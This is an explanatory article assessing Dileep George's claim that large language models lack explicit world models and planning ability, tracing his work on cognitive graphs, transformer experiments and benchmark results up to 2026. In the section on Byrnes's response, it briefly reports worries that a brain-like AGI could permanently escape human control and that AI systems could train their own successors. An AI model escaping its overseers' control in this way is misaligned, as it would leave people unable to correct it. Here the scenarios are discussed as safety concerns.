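# Dileep George's argument that large language models lack robust world models and planning

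## Before ChatGPT: what George means by a world model

Dileep George, an AI and neuroscience researcher, argues that large language models are useful and impressive but lack the kind of world model that lets people plan and act well in new situations. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict the next piece of text, then usually trained further to follow instructions and reason. George thinks this training produces a good model of text, and that making the network bigger improves that model without producing a model of the world. He was already arguing this in 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while he and his colleagues worked on a very different design that learns a map of its surroundings from experience.

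By George's own account, he co-founded the company Numenta with Jeff Hawkins and Donna Dubinsky during his PhD at Stanford, and helped develop its brain-inspired theory of learning, hierarchical temporal memory. In 2010 he left to start Vicarious with Scott Phoenix, aiming to build general intelligence for robots. The American Bazaar dates the sale of Vicarious to April 2022. Alphabet's robotics company Intrinsic bought the business, while George and a smaller team joined the AI laboratory DeepMind, according to Intrinsic's *mission momentum* announcement. He left DeepMind for the Astera Institute in 2026.

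### World models, planning and new situations

A world model is an internal representation of how an environment is laid out and how actions change it, which an agent can use to predict outcomes. Planning means choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where each would lead. A driver is planning with a world model when the usual road home is closed and the driver picks another route without trying every side street. Systematic generalization means correctly recombining known parts and rules in situations unlike those in training. For example, someone who understands "jump twice" and has just learned the verb "hop" can hop twice without being taught to.

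In *Dileep George*, a Modern CTO podcast interview from his years at Vicarious, George described artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people can, as machines that build "rich models of the world" and use them in completely novel situations. Most animals, he said, survive on fixed responses that evolution tuned to their niche. Mammals have a neocortex, which lets them build better models, so a horse's model of the world is richer than a mosquito's. The name of his company, Vicarious, refers in part to thinking an action through without performing it.

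In his undated slides *Working towards human-level intelligence*, George noted that an animal can act on the world without modeling it, and that dinosaurs did very well with brains the size of a walnut. Good performance alone therefore doesn't establish that a system has a world model. One has to change the situation and see whether the system still performs well. But a critic of AI can attribute any success to a well-learned niche, so George's claim is testable only to the extent that he names the altered situations beforehand.

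George, Lázaro-Gredilla and Guntupalli (2020) wrote in *From CAPTCHA to Commonsense* that networks trained by trial and error could beat people at a particular version of a video game but struggled when the game was altered even slightly. They compared each such network to an organism fitted to its niche. In their account, the mammalian brain adds an internal model that can answer many kinds of question, including kinds it never trained on. The niche comparison fits a game-playing network better than it fits an LLM, which a user can turn to many different tasks by changing the prompt.

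Their example from language is a sentence about Sally, who hammers a nail into the floor. Asked whether the nail was horizontal or vertical, people answer by picturing the scene, and much of the knowledge they draw on is non-verbal, stored in the visual and motor parts of the brain. In this view, language controls a simulation that perception and movement have built. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, in the August 2020 episode *Dileep George*, George conceded that quick associations give the right answer most of the time without the simulation, but said he could easily devise tricky cases where they fail. The nail question is therefore a weak test of an LLM, and tricky variants of it are better tests.

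### George on GPT-3

On the same podcast, George discussed GPT-3, OpenAI's newly released model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). He had not tried it and was relying on what other people had posted. He found it intriguing, but said models in this line did not keep track of the state of the world they were describing. They would write of going up a hill to reach a valley, or move a character between places without allowing for travel time. He expected GPT-3 to make fewer of these mistakes than its predecessor because it had trained on more data and could stay coherent over longer stretches. He still considered it a fundamental limitation that GPT-3 had no world model and could not run a simulation to check whether something was true.

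When Fridman asked about GPT-4, GPT-5 and GPT-10, George said they would look more impressive. He compared them with the early statistical models of English by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Those models chose each item based on the previous one, two or three, and their output looked more like English as the context grew longer. In George's view, even the crudest of them has a model of the world in some thin sense. Transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all LLMs, have a far better one, but it is still "a model of the text world." He expected scaling it up to be useful but not to produce AGI or real understanding of language.

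The comparison with Shannon assumes that a transformer differs from a model with a three-item context only in degree, and Fridman questioned this. He suggested that compressing a huge amount of text into a limited network might force the network to discover abstractions much like our concepts. George thought this impossible because "the information is not there." Nobody writes down, he argued, that walking forward is easier than walking backward, or that one has to open a door before going through it. But he allowed that such information could be there if somebody had written it down somewhere, or if the program found it useful for compressing other text. LLM optimists, meaning people who expect systems built on language models to reach general intelligence, think networks learn a great deal in these ways. How much they learn has to be tested by experiment, and George had no measurement to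 offer in 2020.

Fridman then supposed, for argument's sake, that a body of text covered every experience a person could have. George objected to the architecture instead. He said a transformer is feed-forward, with signals passing through it in one direction, whereas the brain is full of feedback connections. He added that intelligence needs interventions, or actions taken in the world, and counterfactual reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. He did not think transformers captured the family of models that these require. The feed-forward objection is weaker than it sounds, because an LLM writing a long answer takes its own earlier words as input at every step, which gives it a kind of loop. George's point about actions does not depend on the feed-forward objection.

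George also retold a joke he had made on Twitter about how a model had read all of quantum mechanics and relativity, and people were asking it to complete text and solve simple puzzles. He said we would ask an AGI to run experiments and revise its hypotheses based on the evidence, which is a demanding standard but a clearer one than "understanding."

In the 2020 essay, George and his colleagues expected AGI to combine neural networks with graphical models (explicit diagrams of which variables depend on which), causal inference and program learning. They conceded that complex graphical models are hard to learn, a problem George's group had already been working on.

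### The clone-structured cognitive graph

A cognitive map is a world model in the form of a graph whose nodes are places or states and whose links are the actions that lead from one to another. People seem to have maps like this. In *From Cognitive Maps to Cognitive Graphs*, Chrastil and Warren (2014) let volunteers explore an unfamiliar environment and found that, when going to a target, they most often chose routes they had not traveled while exploring.

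Such a graph is hard to learn when different places or states look the same to the observer, a problem called perceptual aliasing. Suppose four places form a ring and look, going clockwise, red, white, red, blue. An agent that treats the two reds as one place learns that a clockwise step from red leads to white half the time and to blue half the time. If it is on red and wants to reach blue, one direction takes one step and the other takes three, but it can't tell which is which. The two reds differ only in what lies around them, so the agent has to use its history to tell them apart. If it reached red by stepping clockwise from white, the next clockwise step leads to blue.

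George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, proposed a model that does this, the clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG). It gives one observation several hidden copies, or clones, one for each context in which the observation occurs. On the ring, two copies of red are enough:

| Hidden state | One step clockwise | One step counterclockwise |
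|---|---|---|
| Red A | White | Blue |
| White | Red B | Red A |
| Red B | Blue | White |
| Blue | Red A | Red B |

The designer fixes which observation each hidden state produces, and training never changes this. Red A and Red B, for example, always produce red. The model learns only the transitions, meaning the probability of each action and each next hidden state given the current hidden state. The actions are bare numbers, and the agent isn't told that action 0 means "clockwise" or that it lives on a ring.

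Write *x* for observations, *a* for actions, *z* for hidden states and *C(x)* for the set of copies of observation *x*. The probability that the model assigns to a recorded walk of *N* observations is then

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_N,a_1,\ldots,a_{N-1})=\sum_{z_1\in C(x_1)}\cdots\sum_{z_N\in C(x_N)}P(z_1)\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}P(z_{n+1},a_n\mid z_n)$$

In words, the calculation multiplies the probabilities along each hidden path that could have produced these observations, then adds up the results. For example, an agent starts anywhere on the ring with equal probability and tosses a coin to choose the direction of each step. It steps clockwise three times and sees red, white, red, blue. With two copies of red there are four candidate paths, but only Red A, White, Red B, Blue has a probability above zero. Its probability is 1/4 for the start times 1/2 for each step, or 1/32. A model with a single red gives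 the same walk 1/64. It also gives 1/64 to the clockwise walk red, white, red, white, which is impossible on this ring and has probability zero in the two-copy model. Every further clockwise lap multiplies the two-copy model's advantage by four. Training that searches for the transitions that make the recorded walk most probable therefore strongly favors splitting red in two.

George and colleagues train the model with expectation maximization, which alternates between two steps. Starting from random transition probabilities, the algorithm sweeps forward and backward along the walk and estimates how likely the agent was to be at each hidden state at every moment. This gives an expected count for each move, such as "from Red A, clockwise, to White." The algorithm then sets the transition probabilities in proportion to those counts and repeats both steps. The random start matters because identical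 copies of red would always receive identical counts. If one copy is initially slightly more likely to come before white, repeated rounds can enlarge the difference until the copies specialize.

The procedure can settle on a mediocre solution, a long-standing problem with hidden Markov models, the older family to which the CSCG belongs. In *Learning higher-order sequential structure with cloned HMMs* (2019), Dedieu, Gothoskar, George and colleagues found that keeping the link between hidden states and observations fixed helps a great deal. They tested this on a 24-state machine in which one symbol guaranteed that another would appear eight steps later. With two copies per symbol, their model recovered the machine exactly, while an ordinary hidden Markov model got stuck. The restriction also saves computation, because at each step the algorithm need only consider copies of the two most recent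 observations.

That 2019 model had no actions. On English text, read character by character, it beat LSTMs, an older kind of neural network for sequences, on several datasets. So George's objection to LLMs is very unlikely to be that they learn from sequences. Maximizing the probability of a whole walk is equivalent to predicting each item from those before it, which is next-token prediction. The CSCG differs in that its data include the agent's own actions and it learns an explicit graph that another procedure can search.

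The agent plans by searching this graph. It fixes its current hidden state and its goal, and a forward pass through the graph finds the smallest number of steps in which it can reach the goal. A backward pass then returns the actions. To reach blue, the agent takes one step clockwise from Red B or one step counterclockwise from Red A. If the goal changes to white, the agent can use the same graph to find a new plan without retraining. An agent that starts on red with no history splits its belief between Red A and Red B, and a single step in either direction is enough to determine which one it started in.

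George and colleagues tested this on rooms much bigger than the ring, though still small. One had 48 places and only four colors. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model had recovered the layout, with a few redundant nodes that did not affect its behavior. It also learned a 6-by-8 room that looked uniform except near the walls. In a 9-by-11 version, it could not tell some of the middle places apart.

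Two further experiments come closer to what George means by using a model in a new situation. In one, the model trained on separate walks through two rooms that shared a corner. It joined them into one map and could plan a path between the rooms that no walk had taken. The first room also contained a decoy patch identical to the shared corner, and the model kept it separate. In the other experiment, the researchers kept the transitions learned in one room, put the agent in a second room with different observations, and let it relearn only what each place looked like. After 20 steps along the edge, it found the shortest way back through places it had never visited, and when they blocked that path it found another. This is real transfer, but the second room had the same hidden layout as the first, so the test fell well short of the "completely novel situations" in George's definition. Both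 experiments also used grid rooms with a handful of discrete observations, so they give little evidence about whether the method could scale to the world that people write about.

The model has done better as an account of the brain. *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus* (2025) tracked thousands of neurons in the hippocampus, a region central to memory and navigation, while mice learned two virtual tracks with identical-looking stretches and rewards in different places. The neural activity for those stretches gradually separated, much as copies of red do. Of the models the researchers compared, only the CSCG consistently reproduced the order in which the activity separated. Transformers and LSTMs predicted the next sight on the track with high accuracy but did not naturally form the separated states. This result supports George's argument in that accurate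 prediction does not prove a network has a brain-like map, but it also weakens the argument, because a network can evidently predict well without one.

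## 2023 and 2024: the airship comparison and the transformer experiments

In 2020 George expected larger language models to become more impressive without becoming generally intelligent. By early 2023 ChatGPT was a huge success, and anyone who doubted LLMs had to explain why they worked so well. George offered his explanation on March 30 in a blog post, *Welcome to the exciting dirigibles era of AI* (2023), which compared LLMs to airships.

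Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who works on brain-like AGI, says the comparison casts OpenAI and its competitors as the successful zeppelin companies of the early 1900s, and George and others like him as the Wright brothers, building something that performs far worse than the incumbent but will eventually overtake it. A member of Numenta's online forum, discussing the post, summed up the airship approach as scaling up, adding power and not caring much how natural flight works. George opens his post with the year 1937, evidently a reference to the Hindenburg fire, and points out that heavier-than-air flight had been invented more than 30 years earlier, which shows that an old technology can stay in business long after its replacement exists.

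The comparison shows how LLMs could be both a success and a dead end, but it is not evidence that they are a dead end. Airships had a physical limit, since lifting more weight takes more gas and a bigger, slower craft. George needed a separate argument that LLMs have a limit too. The comparison also makes his view hard to refute in the short run, because each new LLM success can be seen as another successful zeppelin, and the poor performance of his own models as what one would expect from an early airplane.

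Onmanorama (2023) reported that George told a conference in Kochi in October 2023 that AI could so far only assist people, which he called a failure. He predicted that "in 10-20 years", or between 2033 and 2043, there would be software that functions and makes decisions like a human brain. He did not say that LLMs would stall before then, so the forecast is a poor test of his argument about them.

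### Rooms that look alike

George and four Google DeepMind colleagues presented the technical version of the argument in January 2024. Their paper, *Learning Cognitive Maps from Transformer Representations for Efficient Planning* (Dedieu, Lehrach et al., 2024), claimed that ordinary transformers trained on next-token prediction do not learn an explicit world model that can be queried flexibly, and cannot be used for planning or navigation.

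They tested this with perceptual aliasing, the problem George's group had built the clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) to solve. Their main environment was a room of 15 by 20 places with only four colors, in which one 4-by-4 patch appeared twice. An agent moved around the room at random in four directions, with no information about which action was which, no view of the layout and no reward. The training data were 2,048 walks of 400 observations each, with colors and actions alternating, and the transformer learned to predict the next color from everything before it.

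On new walks through the same room, the transformer predicted the next color correctly 99% of the time. Many places shared a color, so it must have been using its history to track its location in some form.

For the planning test, the researchers gave the model a new walk and asked for the shortest route from the agent's position at step 50 to its position at step 350. The shortest route averages about 11 steps, compared with 300 along the walk itself.

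An ordinary transformer has no map to search, so it has to simulate walks by picking some actions, predicting what it would see, and looking for the target's color. Four actions over 11 steps make about 4.2 million possible sequences, and the transformer can't detect when two of them pass through the same place. Color alone also doesn't identify the target, because many other places are the same color. The researchers helped by letting the transformer sample 100 random walks and check each candidate for the target. For each one, it predicted the colors it would see if it took the 50 actions that had followed the target in the recorded walk, then compared them with the recorded colors. This check raised the share of returned routes that led to the target from less than 1% to 39%.

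### Reading a map off a transformer

Dedieu and colleagues then changed the transformer so that a planner could get at what it had learned. They added a discrete bottleneck, a point where everything the network knows about the past has to pass through one entry from a fixed list. After each observation, the transformer outputs a vector of 256 numbers, and the bottleneck replaces it with the nearest of 1,000 learned vectors, or codes:

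$$s_n=\underset{k\in\{1,\ldots,1000\}}{\arg\min}\ \lVert T_n-d_k\rVert^2$$

Here *T<sub>n</sub>* is the transformer's output after observation *n*, *d<sub>k</sub>* is the *k*th code, and *s<sub>n</sub>* is the number of the code it selects. A small network then predicts the next color using only this code and the next action. The transformer selects the code before it receives the agent's next action, so the code has to contain the right prediction for all four moves, which makes it almost a label for a place.

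It isn't quite one, because two places can have identical neighbors. Suppose six places in a ring are colored, clockwise, blue, red, white, red, white, red. Both whites have a red on each side, so a single code for both predicts the next color perfectly. The transformer can merge them without predicting any worse, because it rereads the whole history at every step and can still select the right code for the next place. But the resulting map is wrong. An agent on the first white trying to reach the last red would plan one clockwise step, although the last red is three steps away in either direction. A CSCG has more need to keep the two whites separate, because it carries forward only its current hidden state.

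The researchers' solution was to make the network predict further ahead. Given the next three actions, it had to predict the next three colors from the same code, by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}(n)=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{s=0}^{2}\log p\,(x_{n+s+1}\mid x_1,a_1,\ldots,x_n,a_n,\ldots,a_{n+s})$$

where *x* and *a* are again observations and actions. On the ring, two clockwise steps lead from the first white to white but from the second white to blue, so the network now needs a separate code for each. A second solution was to have it predict the next code along with the next color.

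To get the map, the researchers ran the trained network over the walks and counted how often each action led from one code to another. They discarded rare transitions and merged nodes with the same connections, and what remained was a graph of places and actions, a cognitive map in George's sense. They then looked up the codes for the start and the goal and passed the graph to a standard shortest-path program. The transformer has no part in that search. Dedieu and colleagues reported these averages over ten rooms, counting a problem as solved if the model found a correct route shorter than the recorded walk:

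| Model | Next color correct | Planning problems solved | Route length, as a multiple of the shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 99.0% | 29.5% | 16.8 |
| LSTM | 98.9% | 32.0% | 16.8 |
| Bottleneck, predicting one step | 98.9% | 6.6% | 1.0 |
| Bottleneck, predicting one step and the next code | 98.7% | 99.2% | 1.0 |
| Bottleneck, predicting three steps | 99.1% | 99.6% | 1.0 |

All five models predict about equally well, but they solve anywhere from 7% to nearly 100% of the planning problems. This is good evidence for one part of George's argument, that a network's skill at prediction is a very poor guide to whether a planner can use what it has learned. Adding a bottleneck isn't enough to make planning work well. The model with a bottleneck and one-step prediction does worse than the ordinary transformer because its map is full of false shortcuts, and the few problems it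 solves have very short solutions.

The map could also be used for new kinds of problems without retraining. When the researchers asked for the shortest route that avoided a randomly chosen color where possible, the three-step model still solved 99.6% of the problems, and the average route grew from about 11 steps to 13. The method also worked in simulated 3D rooms, where the agent saw images that the researchers had sorted into 128 categories. The best version, with four bottlenecks side by side, solved nearly every problem in these rooms, compared with 27% for the ordinary transformer. Versions with a single bottleneck failed to learn the rooms at all.

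Dedieu and colleagues go too far when they write in their abstract that the ordinary transformer "cannot be used for planning." Their search used random sampling, and they acknowledge that an exhaustive search would find the shortest route, though it would take an exponential amount of computation. The checking procedure also shows that the network encodes some information about its location, since simulating the same 50 actions from the right place and from a wrong one usually gives different colors. The researchers did not try to extract a map from the ordinary transformer's internal activity, though they cite others who had found internal world models in transformers. Their experiment therefore shows that this information is hard for a planner to extract, but not how much of it the network contains. In 2020 George had said that GPT-3 had no world model. The 2024 claim, that transformers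 have no *explicit* one, is narrower and easier to defend.

### New rooms and new combinations

George's definition of intelligence depends on new situations, but in the experiments so far the agent was always in a room it had trained on. So the researchers also trained models on up to 10,000 smaller rooms and tested them in rooms they had never seen. The models had to learn each new room in context, meaning from the walk itself, without further changes to the network. LLMs do something similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt.

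With 10,000 training rooms, the ordinary transformer predicted 98.5% of colors correctly in the new rooms. It solved 77% of the planning problems, far more than before, but its routes were 25 times longer than necessary. The best bottleneck model predicted 97.7% of colors correctly and solved 97% of the problems with nearly optimal routes. It built an accurate map of each room from the walk.

However, all these rooms had the same underlying pattern. The places fell into four fixed groups, each with a single color, and a new room only changed which four of 30 possible colors the groups had. The models also predicted each color's rank among the colors in the room, an easier target than the color itself, so that they could reuse what they had learned across rooms.

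The bottleneck model did much worse in a further experiment. The researchers numbered the groups one to four and left certain combinations out of training, so that the first group never had the first-ranked color, the second group never had the second-ranked color, and so on. The model predicted 98% of colors correctly in new rooms that followed this rule. Accuracy fell to 57% in rooms that broke the rule once and to 46% in rooms that broke it for all four groups. The model had seen every group and every rank, but not in those combinations. Mapping familiar environments well evidently does not guarantee systematic generalization, since George's own group had built this model to produce explicit maps and it still failed at the ability he says LLMs lack.

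George's group had already used CSCGs to explain in-context learning. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence* (2023), Swaminathan, Dedieu, George and colleagues proposed that a model learns templates with open slots, finds the template that fits the context, and puts the new items into its slots. This resembles the earlier experiment in which an agent kept the transitions from one room and relearned only what each place looked like. They suggested that LLMs work in a similar way. That is a considerable concession, because it would mean that a network trained only on sequences of text can learn abstract structure and apply it to things it has never seen. George could still say that LLMs can't search this structure to make plans, but he would struggle to maintain that they have only memorized which words follow which.

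In the 2024 paper, Dedieu and colleagues also acknowledge a limitation of the CSCG. A standard CSCG stores a number for every pair of hidden states, so its memory requirement grows with the square of the number of states. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and 100 copies of each, it would need to store 25 trillion numbers. The bottleneck model avoids this by counting only the transitions that occur. Dedieu and colleagues also tried reserving a separate set of codes for each observation, as a CSCG does, but found no major benefit. They left this out of their main experiments, partly because it would have stopped the model from sharing codes between rooms with different colors. George's group thus used a transformer for learning and kept the explicit graph, the part of its own approach that mattered for planning.

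### From small transformers to LLMs

Dedieu and colleagues tested no LLM, which is the main limitation of their paper. They trained four-layer transformers from scratch on random walks. Going by the dimensions listed in the paper, these models had about two million parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. An LLM's training data includes descriptions of places, route directions and explanations of search algorithms. An LLM can also write down intermediate steps, and if it can run code and work out the map, it can use the same shortest-path program that did the planning for the bottleneck model. The paper cites other researchers' findings that LLMs planned badly at the time, but its experiments don't establish that those LLMs failed for the same reason as the small transformers.

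The experiment closest to language used an artificial text dataset with a vocabulary of 50 symbols, generated by five different hidden processes. The bottleneck models usually predicted the last symbol of a prompt more accurately than an ordinary transformer (about 96% against 91% on the longest prompts), though the ordinary transformer did better on the shortest prompts with no examples. The graph extracted from one bottleneck model had five clear clusters, one for each process. These results show that the method can find structure in text-like data, but the experiment involved no planning and the dataset was very different from English.

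### Byrnes's response

In 2024 Daniel Faggella interviewed George about where AGI should lead, in *Keep Strong AI as a Tool, Not a Successor*, an episode of the podcast The Trajectory. George said he wanted to build AGI to serve humanity and saw no reason to make people obsolete. He expected society to notice problems and adapt as AI gradually developed.

Byrnes wrote a long reply agreeing with much of George's technical outlook. He also doubts that LLMs are the right kind of algorithm for AGI that can found companies or do innovative science, and thinks the brain's cortex runs a largely uniform learning algorithm that researchers could reproduce. But he is less sure about LLMs than George, LeCun or Marcus are. He wrote that he expects LLMs to level off before they transform the world, but added "who knows, I guess."

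Byrnes worries that researchers will learn how to build a powerful world model before they solve the problem of giving an AGI safe motives. A world model doesn't determine which outcomes an agent will want. In his view, people's basic drives come mainly from the hypothalamus and brainstem, so George's project of working out how the cortex learns will do almost nothing to solve that problem. He gives the example of MuZero, a game-playing program that learns a model and plans with it. If its reward were always zero, it would make random moves forever and would not develop kind intentions by itself. Byrnes could not recall George ever discussing the problem of motives.

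Byrnes also thinks that George's plan to adapt along the way fits badly with the airship comparison. If brain-like AI performs worse than LLMs for most of its development, few people will pay attention to it. Once it overtakes them, the LLM industry's chips, software and engineers could quickly be redirected to improving it. Byrnes thinks that the time between the first obvious problems and an AGI that can permanently escape human control might be a couple of years, or no time at all. He also doesn't expect AGI to remain a tool, because anyone willing to let thousands of AGIs start and run businesses on their own could make enormous amounts of money. These arguments depend on George being right about how AGI will work, which Byrnes assumes in his reply.

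A commenter on the reply questioned that assumption. They accepted that LLMs might never become AGI, but knew of no argument that could settle the matter in advance. They thought that scaling LLMs up over the next few years might produce a system that was clumsy and unsuitable for many purposes, but just good enough to invent a better design within another year or two. Such a system could generate its own practice problems and train new versions of itself on them, using a great deal of computation to make up for inefficient learning. Byrnes replied that his post was about the scenario in which people, not LLMs, invent the new algorithm.

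This is a serious problem for the airship comparison, because zeppelins weren't used to design airplanes. George could be right that LLMs lack the world models that AGI needs and that a different design will replace them, and still be wrong to treat them as a detour. His argument would have to show that LLMs can't do the research that leads to their replacement. Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research is relevant to that question, but the experiments with colored rooms are not.

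## 2025 and 2026: how the argument fared as models improved

In 2020 George expected that scaling up models like GPT-3 would not produce real understanding of language. But in a talk on April 2, 2025, he said of LLMs, "They understand in a way that's very different from how humans understand," a quotation he later reposted with others from the talk. He was speaking at a workshop at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley. According to IVADO's program, *The Future of Language Models and Transformers*, the workshop was about what should come after scaling transformers on static data. George also joined a Simons Institute panel, *The Move Toward AGI*, on why LLMs had surprised even researchers and whether they are enough to reach AGI.

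In another of the quotations, George explains what he thinks the difference is: "Language is a mechanism to control other people's mental simulations." In this view, a sentence is a set of instructions for a simulator that the listener already has. Someone writing a recipe that calls for cracking two eggs into a bowl doesn't add that the shells stay out or that the bowl is the right way up, because anyone who can picture the scene knows this. If George is right, writers systematically omit what readers can simulate for themselves, so a network that learns only from text gets the instructions without the simulator needed to run them.

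However, as George acknowledged in 2020, a network may pick up some of this knowledge from text. A network trained on enough stories about cooks picking bits of shell out of the batter can learn where the shell was supposed to go.

### What George granted, and what he asked of others

A week before the talk, George had been arguing on Bluesky with neuroscientists about whether the brain resembles a transformer. Some of his posts were jokes, including one that the field needed large amounts of data to show that the brain is a large transformer nobody can understand. He was more serious with one opponent, who thought that transformers lead mainly because they suit the available hardware and that other models would do as well at the same scale. George asked which existing model the opponent would bet on and offered to raise the money. When told that building hardware for a different algorithm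 was a scientific problem, he replied that it was purely an engineering one.

George evidently thought that a good alternative to the transformer still had to be invented, and that giving more chips to an existing rival would not be enough. His own clone-structured cognitive graph (CSCG) would be a poor answer to his challenge, since a standard version with a vocabulary the size of an LLM's would need to store trillions of numbers.

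He was also finding LLMs more useful. In May 2025 he came across a paper that tackled many of the same problems as the CSCG without mentioning it, so he asked ChatGPT to compare the two. He was impressed that ChatGPT picked out a relevant quotation and raised partial observability, which he had not mentioned. The CSCG was designed to solve this problem, in which an agent can't see the full state of its surroundings. In October he wrote that building a website for his comics by describing what he wanted to an AI had felt "magical" at times, as long as one was willing to settle for "good enough."

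In both posts, George concedes that the models are useful, which he had never denied. Comparing two papers is still work on text, though it takes more than stringing likely words together. Neither post was about planning in new situations.

### The move to Astera

In February 2026 George left Google DeepMind to become head of AI at the Astera Institute. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, Jed McCaleb (2026), the institute's co-founder and chief executive, committed more than $1 billion over the next decade. George would lead the AGI division and work closely with the neuroscientist Doris Tsao, whose team studies how the brain produces perception. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, George's longtime co-author, moved with him to develop world models with several layers of hidden variables, intended for planning over long horizons.

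McCaleb listed four abilities that current AI lacks, and the list is close to George's argument. Current AI can't plan over long sequences of actions while keeping its goals coherent, and it can't learn continuously from experience as people do. It needs massive datasets for tasks that people learn from a handful of examples. It also fails to generalize robustly to situations that differ meaningfully from its training data.

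McCaleb also accepted that scaling transformers had produced remarkable results and would probably produce more. He justified the funding by arguing that almost everyone is working on one approach, which leaves promising alternatives unexplored. That is a sensible reason to fund George even for someone who thinks he is probably wrong about LLMs.

### A sliding puzzle without tools

The best recent evidence for George's view on planning is *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025), which tested four LLMs on the 8-puzzle. This children's toy is a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap, and the player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order. None of the 181,440 solvable starting positions needs more than 31 moves. Unlike in George's rooms, the whole state is visible and the rules are known, so a model doesn't have to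 learn a map. It only has to keep track of the board and search for a solution.

The models could not run code or use other tools. Each got one attempt at each of 50 puzzles under three kinds of prompt: the rules alone, the rules with worked examples, and the rules with the same examples worked through as a search. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% of the puzzles with the search examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one puzzle, and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B solved none. The most common failure for both was an illegal move, which means they were no longer tracking the board correctly.

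Schepanowski and Ling then let the models continue from the last valid position for up to three more attempts. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when they gave it an explanation of each error and the length of the shortest solution. Its successful runs took 24 minutes and 49 moves on average, although 21 would have been enough.

In the final test, software listed the legal moves at every step and the model only had to choose one. No model solved any puzzle. Every GPT-5-Thinking run ended because the model returned to an earlier position. GPT-5-mini mostly wandered until it reached the 50-move limit.

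Schepanowski and Ling interpret this as a planning failure that remains even when illegal moves are ruled out. But they queried the model afresh for each move, giving it the current board and its previous move, with no record of earlier positions or of any plan it had made. The result still counts against these models, because a reliable planner could have solved the puzzle again from each new position, but it doesn't show that they would have failed if they had kept their reasoning from one move to the next.

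The ban on code matters even more for George's argument. Schepanowski and Ling acknowledge that LLMs can often solve such problems by writing a simple search program. They banned code to test what the model can do by itself, which is a reasonable scientific question, but someone deciding whether an AI system can plan a delivery route will let it run code. The study was also small, covered a single puzzle and predates the models of 2026.

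### ARC-AGI-3

*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is a harder test for LLMs and a fairer test of George's argument. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of colored cells and has a few keys and sometimes a click, but gets no instructions or stated goal. The player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess what counts as winning, and plan. The designers avoided language, numbers and familiar symbols. To keep the games distinct, they checked whether one program could solve two of them while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs, which would mean the games were probably too similar.

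These are close to the altered situations that George's argument requires. The designers represented the games as graphs of states linked by actions, as George's cognitive maps do with environments. Their software identified each state by its picture and hidden variables, so two identical screens could be different states, like the two reds on the ring.

The scoring rewards efficient learning. If a typical successful human player finishes a level in *h* actions and the AI takes *a* actions, the level score is

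$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap on the extra credit for beating the human. An AI that needs twice as many actions gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and levels the AI doesn't finish score zero. The human figure of 100% means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it, not that everyone did.

Late in 2025 the evidence favored George. Frontier LLMs scored 0% on a preview of the ARC-AGI-3 games. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) described a program that recorded the states it had visited in an explicit graph and explored them systematically. The program clearly beat the best LLMs. When the full benchmark came out in March 2026, the top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. In a game with five levels, finishing only the easy first level at human efficiency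 is worth about 7%, so these models were failing almost from the start.

By September the picture had reversed. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported its scores alongside those of its rivals:

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
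|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

A model would score 70.3% if it finished every level with about 19% more actions than the human baseline, but it could also reach that score by playing some games perfectly and failing others.

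The standard setup carries forward only the notes the model saves, while the adapted setup preserves its full reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. The adapted setup doesn't explain the games or supply a planner. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported in July that preserving reasoning and compressing histories tripled the scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With both changes, the model finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. This makes the zero in the last 8-puzzle test look less damning, because the models in that test also had to restart their reasoning at every move.

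*ARC-AGI-3* describes a setup that people designed for particular games, which raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. The designers had contributed much of the intelligence in that setup. The adapted setup is general-purpose, so its scores are much better evidence about the model.

Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, and George could then call the result another well-learned niche. The ARC Prize Foundation thinks something like this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. Gemini 3, for example, used the benchmarks' color code in its reasoning without being told it. But the scored ARC-AGI-3 games are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. If practice lets a model learn a private game's rules as efficiently as a person can, the result is hard to dismiss as a narrow habit.

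### Where the world model is

These results contradict George's 2020 claim that GPT-3 had no world model and could not run a simulation, at least if he meant it to apply to later models. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned games it had never seen into compact symbolic world models. It wrote the mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking the state and planning its moves. It built these models while playing and used them to win, which is what George had said intelligence requires. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) pointed out in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that it remains unknown how robust this ability is outside such games.

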